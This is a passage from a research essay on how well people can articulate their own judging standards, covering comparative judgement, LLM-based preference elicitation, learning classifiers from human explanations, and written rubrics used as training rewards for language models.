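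An essay that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units better wins 88%. The model finds the qualities that best explain all the choices. To measure reliability, researchers compare the variance of the estimated qualities, V, with the average squared error of the estimates, E:

reliability = (V − E) / V

If V is 4 and E is 0.4, reliability is 0.90. In 2019 San Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 such assessments and concluded that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. At 30 comparisons per draft, the shop would need 1,500 comparisons for its hundred drafts, because each comparison involves two drafts. At a minute each, they would take 25 hours.

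In 2012, Alastair Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.96 for children's writing, using an adaptive version in which a computer pairs pieces that seem about equally good. Tom Bramley then showed by simulation that adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient, and he obtained substantial coefficients even from random judgements. If judges decide by coin toss, the computer still pairs winners with winners and losers with losers after the first round. The two groups rarely meet again, so nothing corrects the accidental split between them, and the final scores spread out as if the pieces differed in quality.

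High reliability also comes partly from pooling many judgements. If one examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.6, the average of five independent examiners' marks has a reliability of 5 × 0.6 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 0.88. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of examiners' time. High reliability also doesn't show that judges are responding to the right things, since they could agree closely because they all prefer longer essays.

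The method also fails to show the manager which drafts are good enough to send, because it only ranks them. The writer of a losing draft doesn't learn what to change. The method may not reproduce the checker's usual standard either, since people weigh attributes differently when they choose between options than when they rate them.

### Language models that ask and suggest

A language model can conduct an interview at almost no cost. Much of the recent work began with *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Belinda Li and colleagues. In the experiments, a model interviewed people for a few minutes about which articles they would like to read, when they thought stealing food was acceptable, or what they counted as a valid email address. It asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for them to judge. It then predicted their answers to new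 cases. Its predictions were often better when based on the interviews than on instructions people wrote themselves, and people said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

In the shop, the model might ask the checker whether a reply may apologise before anyone knows whose fault the delay was. She says it may if the apology is for the wait and not for a mistake. She might never have put that distinction in a written rule.

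Another approach is to ask people about cases where possible interpretations of their request differ. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that helps programmers check whether generated code does what they meant. Given the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", a model writes several programs. The system finds an input for which they give different outputs, such as the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, and asks the user whether the answer should be 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly evaluated the code rose from 40% to 84%. The problems came from benchmarks, so the study tested whether developers could recognise correct code for fairly small, well-defined tasks.

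People who have to write criteria for a model's outputs often get stuck in the same way as the checker. In *MetricMate* (2025), Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital chatbot and asked them to list criteria. They could easily pick out poor replies but struggled to say what was wrong with them. One person objected to a reply containing "it sucks", paused, and could only say that replies shouldn't be like that. Two liked the chatbot's sympathetic small talk, while another thought it wasted time. The researchers then built a tool that lets users sort examples into groups and has a model suggest what each group has in common. The six sessions helped shape the tool's design, so they can't show whether its suggestions match users' verdicts.

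Suggested criteria vary with their source. Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues (2024) compared criteria from nutrition and education experts, lay users, and language models. The experts' criteria were more specific to the subject, while lay users paid more attention to clarity and presentation. The models' criteria tended to be general and to follow the wording of the task. Participants also revised their criteria after seeing outputs, as the EvalGen participants had. If a model proposes "polite, clear and accurate" to the checker, she will probably agree without the manager learning anything about her.

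### Recognising a criterion or adopting one

People can often recognise what they can't put into words, as the chick sexer Heimer Carlson did when he saw the psychologists' sketch. A suggestion like that can save someone hours of searching for words.

But people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they hadn't made, so the checker might well agree to a criterion she had never used and then defend it. When Li's participants said the questions had raised new considerations, some may have remembered a standard they already had, and others may have formed one on the spot.

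A model's suggestions can shift people's opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. The study didn't test error criteria, but a person who hasn't yet decided what counts as a cold reply is probably no harder to influence.

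The practitioners in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* could enter the verdict they expected for each output and compare it with the model's verdict and explanation. When the verdicts differed, some practitioners reworded the criterion, some switched to another model, and some changed their own verdict. Those who changed their verdict may have spotted their own mistake or been persuaded by a fluent explanation.

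The manager can test for this by collecting verdicts before showing any suggestions. Suppose the investigator finds five criteria that fit the checker's first hundred verdicts, and mixes them with five that sound equally sensible but don't fit. Accepting four from each group would be no evidence of how she judged, but accepting four that fit and only one that doesn't would suggest she recognises something about how she judged. Researchers ran a similar test when they asked doctors to pick out their own policies from among their colleagues'. The criteria that don't fit could still influence her later verdicts, so those should be kept separate from the first hundred.

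### Checking a formula by reading it

An interviewer usually finishes by reading the rule back and asking whether it is right. Engineers can state the rule exactly in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". An exact rule has only one reading, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to check than an English sentence.

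Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults. STL is signal temporal logic, which can also state time limits. Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a rule for one team's movements, and had to say whether the rule was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. If it wasn't, they had to say whether it allowed a losing plan or couldn't be followed at all. On average, they answered 45% correctly. Guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but half the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

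People were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Only 13 were familiar with formal methods, and they did somewhat better but were very confident whether right or wrong. Translating the symbols into English made no detectable difference, so the notation can't have been the main difficulty. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning to help people check such rules, but the task remained hard.

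These participants were checking rules that somebody else had written for an unfamiliar game. The checker would be reading her own rule about letters, which should be easier, so 45% isn't an estimate of how well she would do. The bias towards saying yes is more likely to carry over. Siu and colleagues also found signs of this bias in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. These students and researchers did better at their task than the capture-the-flag participants did at theirs, but were generally worse at spotting a mismatch than a match.

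Experts also overlook what a precise rule permits. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include all the shared elements. A blank reply likewise satisfies the checker's rule, because it promises nothing.

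Human review is still useful. In *AuXSpec* (2026), reviewers examined the formal specifications of 300 programming problems. Of 14 errors in the specifications, review alone found nine, even though the researchers had already completed proofs that used the wrong statements. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted. Reviewers also miss errors, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes faults as small as a missing pair of brackets that change what a rule requires.

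People seem to do better when they judge what a rule would do. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people, without writing a formula, taught a robot to set a table, and the robot never set it incorrectly in the tests. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), a system used its own narrated demonstrations to show 20 people what it had learned. Most had time for only one round of corrections. The corrections made the learned programs about 17% more complete on average.

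The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) learns a user's rule by asking them to judge sequences of events, without ever showing them a formula. It keeps every formula that fits the answers so far and asks about a sequence that one of them allows and another forbids. In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One formula requires only a delivery at some point after a pickup, so the program asks about a pickup, a second pickup and then a delivery. The user rejects this sequence, which eliminates that formula. The program also asks whether anything required is missing, and the answer reduced the number of sequences the user had to judge from 20 to 16.

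Across 36 target rules, the program needed an average of about six answers beyond an initial ten. However, the answers came from a simulated user that never made a mistake or changed its standard. The program permanently discards any formula that contradicts an answer, so a single error can eliminate the correct formula. If the checker answered 95% of such questions correctly, the chance that all 16 answers were correct would be 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 44%. A version for real people would need to repeat some questions, allow for a few wrong answers, and detect whether the checker's standard changed during the questioning.

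## What a learning system gains and loses from a user's explanations

A system that learns from explanations can make a bigger mistake than one that drops a formula after a single wrong answer. If it treats the checker's sentence about promises as certain, it discards all other rules at once and cannot recover them, whatever verdicts she gives later.

Most systems that learn from people use labels, which are verdicts such as "accept" or "reject" given without reasons. Since at least the mid-2000s, researchers have tried adding reasons, because one good explanation could replace many labels.

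### Eight possible rules

Suppose the system starts with eight equally likely rules that the checker might be using, such as rejecting impossible promises or rejecting stiff greetings. If four of the rules would reject a certain draft and four would pass it, her verdict eliminates four of them. Three well-chosen verdicts are enough to identify the right rule if she makes no mistakes, while a correct explanation identifies it immediately. A bit is the amount of information that halves the possibilities, so each verdict gives at most one bit and the explanation gives three.

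Suppose that people in her position name the right rule 70% of the time, and otherwise name one of the other seven at random. A system that treats her statement as certain is wrong 30% of the time. It also can't correct the error, because it has given every other rule a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

A more careful system calculates how likely she was to make this statement under each rule. The chance was 70% if the rule she named is right, and 30% / 7, or about 4.3%, if a particular rival is right. The odds for the named rule over that rival therefore start at 0.70 / 0.043, or about 16 to 1.

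Her verdicts can then change those odds. Suppose they follow her real rule nine times in ten. When the two rules disagree about a draft and her verdict matches the rival rule, that verdict is nine times as likely if the rival is her real rule (0.9 against 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 9). Two such verdicts bring the odds to 16.3 / (9 × 9), or about 1 to 5, so the system now favours the rival.

If she named the right rule, this caution does little harm, since the chance that two such verdicts both contradict it is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If she named the wrong one, her statement delays the system by only one or two verdicts.

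An unreliable explanation is still useful, especially when there are many possible rules. With eight rules, a statement that is right 70% of the time carries about 1.3 bits of information, as much as between two and three well-chosen verdicts from this checker. With 1,024 rules, it carries about 6.1 bits, more than ten such verdicts.

The example assumes that people's errors are random, but Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to name whichever rule sounds most plausible. Suppose there are 80 checkers, ten using each rule. The ten who use the rule about promises all name it. Of the other 70, 49 name their own rule correctly and 21 say "promises" because it sounds sensible. Only 10 of the 31 people who name that rule use it, or about 32%, while everyone who names a different rule is right. A system that assumed random errors would greatly overestimate how often the most common answer is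 correct.

### Marking the words that matter

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases in film reviews that showed whether a review was positive or negative. They called these phrases rationales. For each highlighted phrase, their program makes a copy of the review without it. It then trains a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. For a positive review, the training asks for

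w · x − w · v ≥ µ

where w is the list of weights, x is the original review, v is the copy and µ is the required gap. In other words, the classifier should be surer about the original than about the copy. If the checker highlights "by Thursday at the latest" in a rejected draft, the classifier should be more inclined to reject the draft with those words than without them. The program can violate this requirement at a cost, so a few badly chosen phrases don't ruin the result.

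With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting rationales in only half the reviews raised it to 91.7%. However, highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four people timed and more than quadrupled it for the fourth, so it is fairer to compare reviews with rationales to twice as many without them. Accuracy was 89.3% with 800 reviews with rationales and 88.5% with 1,600 reviews without them, an advantage of under one percentage point for about the same effort. Rationales are more clearly worthwhile when examples are scarce.

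The classifier also needed the text the annotator had left unmarked. Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave worse results than training on the reviews with those phrases removed. People could also cite the same sentence for opposite verdicts. In "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", one annotator highlighted a reason to call the review positive, and another highlighted a reason to call it negative.

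These gains don't show that people know their own standards. The annotator whose rationales trained the classifier was one of the researchers, who already knew whether each review was positive or negative and had to find support for that answer. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that rationales chosen by a program, which has no memory of liking or disliking a film, helped just as much as human ones. The classifier benefited from having useful passages marked, regardless of who or what marked them.

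Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treated rationales as imperfect evidence, much as the careful system treats the checker's statement. The 2007 paper had suggested that a model of annotators should allow for those who lose patience, mark phrases sloppily or favour certain kinds of reason. The 2008 model assumes that annotators know the true weights and choose phrases with some randomness, but people who are guessing at their own standards don't know those weights.

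*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) used experts' rationales to help models identify the primary site of a cancer from pathology reports. The rationales improved performance, but not consistently. One explanation in the paper is that an expert's reasons may contradict patterns in the reports that help the model, including accidental ones. The paper also warns that a rationale can be highly plausible without being faithful.

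### Letting users choose the features

Another approach is to ask people which features matter in general, instead of asking them to highlight phrases in each example. *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) found that this could help considerably if an "oracle" identified the most predictive features, though real users are less reliable. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a program that asks people to label both words and documents and learns quickly enough to use their answers during the session.

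In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let users see a program's reasons and then correct those reasons. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball" and showed which words had led to each prediction. Users could label messages, add or remove words, and drag a bar to make a word count for more or less. Raising a word's bar made the program act as if it had seen the word more often in messages on that topic. If "goalie" had appeared twice in the hockey messages, a user could make it count as if it had appeared ten times.

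The researchers gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve the predictions, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty of them used the full program, and 37 used a version that accepted only labels. The researchers measured success by F1, which combines recall and precision into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The checker's rule had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.60, so its F1 was 0.65. F1 ranges from 0 for a classifier that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one.

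Users of the full EluciDebug program labelled an average of 47 messages and reached an average F1 of 0.85, while those who could only label messages labelled 182 and reached 0.77. But EluciDebug used only a small set of words, partly so that people could understand its explanations. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's many labels became more useful, and that group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. When the groups were compared after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group never did better.

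In this study, the right answer for each message was the newsgroup it came from, so users were contributing knowledge of sport rather than describing a standard of their own. Their task may also have been easy, because with only ten labelled messages almost any sensible word would help.

Users can also make a classifier worse. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied people choosing features for a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. On average, their changes didn't improve the program, and could make it less accurate on new texts by fitting it too closely to the examples at hand. A user might also delete a useful feature because it looks like a mistake. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of the word "problems", which predicts positive product reviews, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems.

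### Turning sentences into labelling rules

Highlighting can't express every reason. If the checker rejects a draft because it lacks an apology, there are no words to highlight. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, therefore let people explain each label in a sentence. In one task, people decided whether a news sentence suggested that two people it named were married. Someone might answer, "True, because the words 'his wife' come right before person 2."

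Their system, BabbleLabble, translates the sentence into several possible rules, since it may be ambiguous. It discards any rule that mislabels the example the person was explaining, labels every example alike, or duplicates another rule. It applies the remaining rules to thousands of unlabelled examples and estimates each rule's reliability from how often it conflicts with the others. Finally, it trains a classifier on the resulting labels. This classifier can learn clues that nobody mentioned, and it scored 4.3 points higher on average than the rules alone.

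Collecting 30 explanations took about as long as collecting 60 labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Does this enzyme act on this protein? | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

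In every task, explanations worked much better than labels for the same effort, but labels overtook them once there were enough. Explanations probably had a huge advantage in the marriage task because news reports usually signal a marriage with a few words that anyone can list, and because only 8% of the sentences described a married couple, so 60 labels would include about five positive examples. The manager would face the same problem if only a few drafts in a hundred were bad, because most of the checker's labels would be "accept" and reveal little about what she rejects.

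The explanations for the disease task also weren't spontaneous. Somebody had translated an earlier project's labelling rules from computer code into English. They show what a system can learn from a good set of explanations, but not how well people come up with them.

Hancock and colleagues also tested whether people could have given better rules. They took the correct translation of each explanation and changed one part at a time, and found a more accurate rule 57% of the time. One person, for example, explained a label by saying that "husband" came right before the first person's name. As a general rule, this was only 13.6% accurate, while checking for "husband" before the second person's name was 66.2% accurate. The person had correctly described a feature of one sentence, but the feature made a poor rule for other sentences. The same could happen if the manager turned the checker's comment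 on a single draft into a policy.

### Correcting a model's reasons

Many modern classifiers use features that people can't understand or edit directly. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes a way for people to advise such classifiers anyway. A separate program explains a prediction as a weighted list of understandable features, and the user responds in the same terms. The system then creates artificial examples that represent those features and retrains the original classifier on them.

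In the shop, such a system might report that it rejected a draft mainly because of the greeting. The checker might reply that greetings don't matter. If she is right, her correction keeps the system from rejecting good replies over an accidental pattern. But if stiff greetings put her off without her noticing, she has told the system to ignore something that predicts her verdicts. The manager may be happy with that, since a good reply shouldn't fail because of its greeting. The system would then follow the standard the checker endorses instead of her criterion in use.

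A system can learn to reproduce someone's explanations without learning from them. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes language models that write explanations as a particular annotator would. In one version, a classifier first predicts the label, then a second model receives the predicted probabilities and writes the explanation. Training doesn't connect the two models, so the second could learn to sound like the annotator without the annotator's reasons affecting the predicted label.

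### What an explanation can and cannot supply

Highlighted phrases, labelling rules and accounts of someone's reasoning give a system different information, although researchers often call all of them explanations. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) classes highlighted text as evidence, which shows where to look but not how the text supports the label. A procedure is a rule the system can apply directly, such as checking whether "and his wife" appears between two names. A "proximal mechanism" describes how the text leads to the label and is closest to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation.

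Tan also points out that researchers get different answers because they ask different questions. Some have asked for the most important words that recommend a film, and others for all the words that express a sentiment. People looking for personal attacks in online comments have nothing to highlight when a comment contains none. Likewise, the checker has plenty to mark in a draft she rejected, but she may have accepted another simply because she found nothing wrong with it.

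Like Nisbett and Wilson, Tan doubts that people who give the right label can always explain it. Tan adds that even valid explanations leave out most of the reasoning, and is particularly sceptical of treating human explanations as the correct answer when training or testing a model, because people also explain wrong labels and tasks they do badly.

BabbleLabble's results are compatible with this criticism, since Tan accepts that incomplete explanations can be useful. BabbleLabble tests each rule against an example, compares it with other rules and lets the final classifier learn patterns that no explanation mentioned. It needs explanations to be informative on average, but it doesn't need every one to be true.

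### Three ways to build a comment filter

Most of the studies above scored the system against an answer that didn't depend on the user, such as the topic of a message. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could teach a system their own standard. They recruited 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates, and asked them to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each participant labelled 100 real comments "Keep" or "Remove". The researchers used these labels only to test the filters, not to train them.

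Participants then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each. For one, they labelled more comments, which the program selected because its predictions for them were least certain. For another, they wrote rules that combined lists of words and exceptions, with help from suggested synonyms. For the third, they wrote prompts describing the comments they wanted to remove, and a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 applied them.

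The participants had different standards. For half the comments, at most 75% of the people who judged them agreed. On average, participants removed 35 of their 100 comments. The table compares the filters built with prompts to the others after 15 minutes.

| | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.141 higher | 0.105 higher |
| Recall | 0.205 higher | 0.232 higher |
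| Precision | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Accuracy | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

F1 could improve while accuracy stayed the same because its formula leaves out the comments that a filter correctly keeps. Suppose 35 of 100 comments are unwanted. One filter catches 14 of them and wrongly removes 7 others, so it gets 72 comments right and has an F1 of 0.50. A second filter catches 21 and wrongly removes 14. It also gets 72 right, but its F1 is 0.60. On this test, a filter that removed everything would have an F1 of 0.52, while one that removed nothing would get 65 comments right but have an F1 of 0.

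Whether prompts were better therefore depends on what someone wants from a filter. One participant was willing to lose some harmless comments to avoid unpleasant ones, while another would rather see crazy comments than be in an echo chamber. When asked which system they would use in real life, participants did not clearly favour any one method.

With prompts, participants reached on average 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and then improved little, whereas the filters built from labels and rules kept improving. The lead of prompts over rules shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.105 at fifteen. More time might have reduced it further, as more labels did in Hancock and colleagues' experiments. Participants mostly added new categories of comment to remove, which raised recall. They seldom made existing categories more precise because they found that harder.

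Writing prompts also involved less unpleasant reading. Participants looked at an average of 53 comments, compared with 133 while labelling and 127 while writing rules.

These results don't isolate the value of an explanation, because each method used a different kind of program. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about insults and threats, while the labelling program had to learn each person's standard from a modest number of examples. The researchers had also chosen the comments so that about half were toxic according to an automatic test. GPT-4 might have done fairly well with the instruction "remove toxic comments", which could explain why prompts did so well so early. Comparing participants' prompts with a single general instruction would measure what their own descriptions added.

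It may also have helped that participants labelled the 100 test comments before describing what they wanted to remove, since some may have formed their standard while labelling. The researchers told them to label consistently and to revise earlier labels if their criteria changed, but participants could still have changed their minds later while building the filters.

### A wrong statement or a wrong reading

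A user may disagree with a filter's decisions because she described her standard badly or because the model interpreted a good description incorrectly. Some of Wang and colleagues' participants had trouble describing their standards. They reacted to comments intuitively, lacked an overall view of what bothered them and found it easier to label comments. One trusted an algorithm more than herself to find trends in the labels. Another said that people's preferences change without their noticing, so written instructions can go out of date.

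In other cases, the model seems to have misread the instruction. One participant asked it to remove harmful descriptions, and it removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another made her verdict on a comment clear by pasting it in as an example of what to remove, but the model still kept it. The researchers wanted fast responses and had the model judge comments in batches of ten, which may have contributed to such errors.

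Many cases are harder to classify. One participant wanted to remove serious personal attacks and complained that the model also removed minor ones, such as calling someone a fool. Perhaps the model didn't apply a distinction the prompt made, or perhaps the prompt didn't say how serious an attack had to be. Another participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments. That instruction was accurate, but nobody could have followed it without seeing the video, and the model had no information about the video's subject.

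The manager could separate the two problems by giving the checker's rule to both the model and several colleagues. Suppose the colleagues' verdicts match the checker's on 81 of 100 drafts and the model's match on 70. The gap of 11 is roughly how many more drafts the model gets wrong because it interprets the rule less well than people do. If the checker matches her own earlier verdicts on 90 drafts when she judges them again, at least nine of the colleagues' 19 mismatches reflect what the rule leaves out or gets wrong. This split is approximate, because colleagues can use common sense to fill gaps in a rule, but it shows which problem to work on first.

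Hancock and colleagues made a similar comparison by translating every explanation by hand. BabbleLabble had failed to translate some correctly, mostly because people used phrases it didn't know. Only 2% of these failures were human errors, where the explanation contradicted its own example. Yet perfect translations raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8, because BabbleLabble had already discarded most of the bad translations, and those it kept were often about as useful as the correct ones.

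GPT-4 was an early model by current standards, and newer ones probably misread fewer instructions. But a higher score from a newer model wouldn't prove this, because the model might instead be better at guessing what people generally dislike, which would make up for what the checker left out of her rule. To check, the manager could ask the same model to judge the drafts without the rule. If it matches the checker's verdicts almost as often, the rule has added little.

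Reading an explanation more accurately also can't correct a mistake in it. Suppose the checker says she rejects every promise the shop may not keep, but she actually accepts vague ones such as "we hope to deliver by Thursday". A less accurate model might miss the vague promises and agree with her by accident. A model that followed her statement exactly would reject them, and the manager would need her verdicts to discover that the statement was wrong.

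## How much of a shared standard written criteria can carry

Developers of language models now use rules like the checker's on a much larger scale. One model grades answers by written criteria, and another learns to write answers that get higher grades. If the criteria leave out a quality that people care about, training doesn't reward the second model for learning it.

The manager can test the checker's rule against her verdicts. Spangher and colleagues ran a similar test on groups, such as readers who vote on stories and editors who choose front-page articles. They measured how well written criteria could predict a group's verdicts, and how much better a model could predict them by learning from the verdicts directly.

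### From a rubric to a reward

Some developers write a short list of general principles, often called a constitution. In a method that Anthropic researchers described in 2022, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices replace those of human raters in training. Other developers use a separate rubric for each question, which can be much more specific.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how a rubric becomes a reward, the number that training pushes upwards. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. A judge model says whether each criterion applies to the answer. Ignoring the minus signs, the reward is

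reward = (weight of merits present + weight of faults absent) / (weight of all criteria)

Suppose the shop's rubric gives a weight of 5 to "gives a realistic delivery date", 3 to "apologises for the wait" and −2 to "blames the customer". A reply that gives a realistic date and doesn't blame the customer, but doesn't apologise, scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Adding an apology raises the score to 1. A cold reply can also score 1, so this rubric doesn't reward the model for writing a warmer one.

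*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model with such rewards on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. When a different model graded fresh answers, the result also suggested improvement but was inconclusive. Even a clear rise would show only that judge models marked more criteria as met, not that people preferred the answers.

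Judge models don't always apply criteria as people do. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has 2,593 criteria for research reports, models' yes-or-no verdicts matched people's with an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76, averaged over the possible verdicts. When partial credit was added as a third option, F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, though some fall is expected with more options. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best judge model chose the same research plan as the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Another model agreed with the majority almost as often, 73.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27.

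### Criteria written by people and by models

Writing a rubric for every question is a lot of work, so developers often have a model do it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), two OpenAI models turned reference answers in medicine and science into 7 to 20 criteria per question, each labelled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall".

Model-written rubrics only partly agree with human-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.55 for the scores that answers received under the two kinds of rubric. The method in *Rubricon* (2026) averaged 0.43 across four benchmarks. These figures don't show which kind of rubric is better, because that would require comparing both with the same people's verdicts. *Rubricon* also compared model-written rubrics with people's preferences and found fairly low agreement for every method, but the benchmark's designers had chosen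 difficult examples.

Clarifying written criteria may not make them convey people's standards any better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human verdicts made judge models agree more with one another, but not with people. According to earlier research it cites, concrete examples tend to improve agreement with people, while complicated rubrics and criteria expanded by a model reduce it.

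Scoring each criterion separately can also move a model away from people's overall judgements. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) measured how similarly people and models ranked work, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one of three comparisons, agreement was at most 0.40 when models scored each criterion separately and people judged the work as a whole. It was at least 0.54 when models judged the work as a whole and people scored each criterion separately. The other two comparisons showed almost no difference, so the study only weakly supports Sadler's complaint that scores on listed criteria may not add up to a marker's impression.

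People also disagree about how to apply written rules. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Three predictors of the same verdict

Spangher and colleagues used verdicts that people had already given for their own reasons. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgements, mostly votes, likes and similar reactions. It covers mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humour. In its 42 prediction tasks, the verdict comes from a gatekeeper who accepts or rejects a text, experts who pick a few winners, or a crowd that votes.

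For each task, the researchers tried to build three predictors:

- The first uses only programs, which can check whether software passes its tests or measure the length of a story's paragraphs.
- The second adds written criteria that a language model applies, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud.
- The third, the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and the verdicts themselves. One version also receives the scores from the other predictors, and the researchers use whichever version does better.

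The articulability gap is the difference in performance between the last two.

They measure performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. If one story that readers upvoted heavily and one that they didn't are picked at random, AUC is the chance that the predictor gives the first a higher score. A predictor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

One task uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts.

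| Predictor of story upvotes | AUC | Amount above chance | Share of the full model's amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.109 | 37% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.292 | 100% |

Together, the written criteria and the programs therefore account for about 57% of the signal that the full model can predict. The remaining 43% is a gap of 0.127. Even the full model puts about one pair in five in the wrong order, so these are not percentages of everything that readers care about.

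The 57% figure also depends on the unit. If each predictor's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for the popular stories and one for the rest, AUCs of 0.665 and 0.792 correspond to about 0.06 and 0.20 bits of information per story. The criteria then carry only about 30% as much information as the stronger predictor. When Spangher and colleagues recalculated their results in bits, the predictors ranked the same in 40 of 47 comparisons, but the 57% should still be read as a share of AUC above chance, not of readers' taste.

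### What the criteria miss in each field

The researchers had a full model for only 28 of the tasks, and one of their analyses gives field averages for 19. The table shows the share of the predictable signal that the criteria missed, first averaged over the field's tasks and then for individual tasks.

| Field | Tasks | Field average | Lowest and highest single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3 | 39% | 36% and 42% |
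| Creative writing | 2 | 39% | 34% and 43% |
| Humour | 3 | 15% | 13% and 19% |
| Software | 4 | 14% | 8% and 28% |
| Public comments on proposed rules | 2 | 14% | 12% and 15% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 12% | 5% and 26% |
| Press releases | 1 | 11% | 11% |

The written criteria missed about a quarter of the signal in some mathematics and software tasks, even though developers often treat these as fields where a program can check the answer. In software, the largest gap was in predicting which proposed changes a project would accept.

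The averages also depend on which tasks the researchers included. Standards for judging creative writing would look easier to put into words if the table included the task based on an annual list of the 50 best very short stories, where the criteria did better than the full model. But that task had fewer than 1,600 stories, so the full model may have had too little data to learn from.

On one large joke forum, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.721 and the full model 0.760, so the criteria carried about 85% of the signal. Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the most useful criteria were how shareable a joke was and how well it misdirected the reader. Programs carried much less of the signal across humour as a whole, with a median of 30%.

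A criterion can work for one judge and not for another. A person might struggle to apply "shareable", whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what spreads online. When asked whether regular readers would find a joke cheap or overused, however, the judge model answered yes for 99% of jokes. It was shown the jokes one at a time and couldn't tell which ones this forum's readers had seen before.

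### A crowd with several standards

Written criteria tended to miss more when a verdict combined more people's judgements, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. The median gap in AUC was 0.047 for crowd votes and 0.022 for experts' selections. Spangher and colleagues think this fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group. But the number of judges explains only about 15% of the variation between tasks. It is also hard to separate from the kind of verdict, since crowds vote and single gatekeepers accept or reject.

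A crowd can also seem to share one unwritten standard when its members actually have several different standards that they could write down. If half the shop's customers like jokes in replies and half hate them, a single rule about jokes will predict their ratings badly, even though every customer could state a preference.

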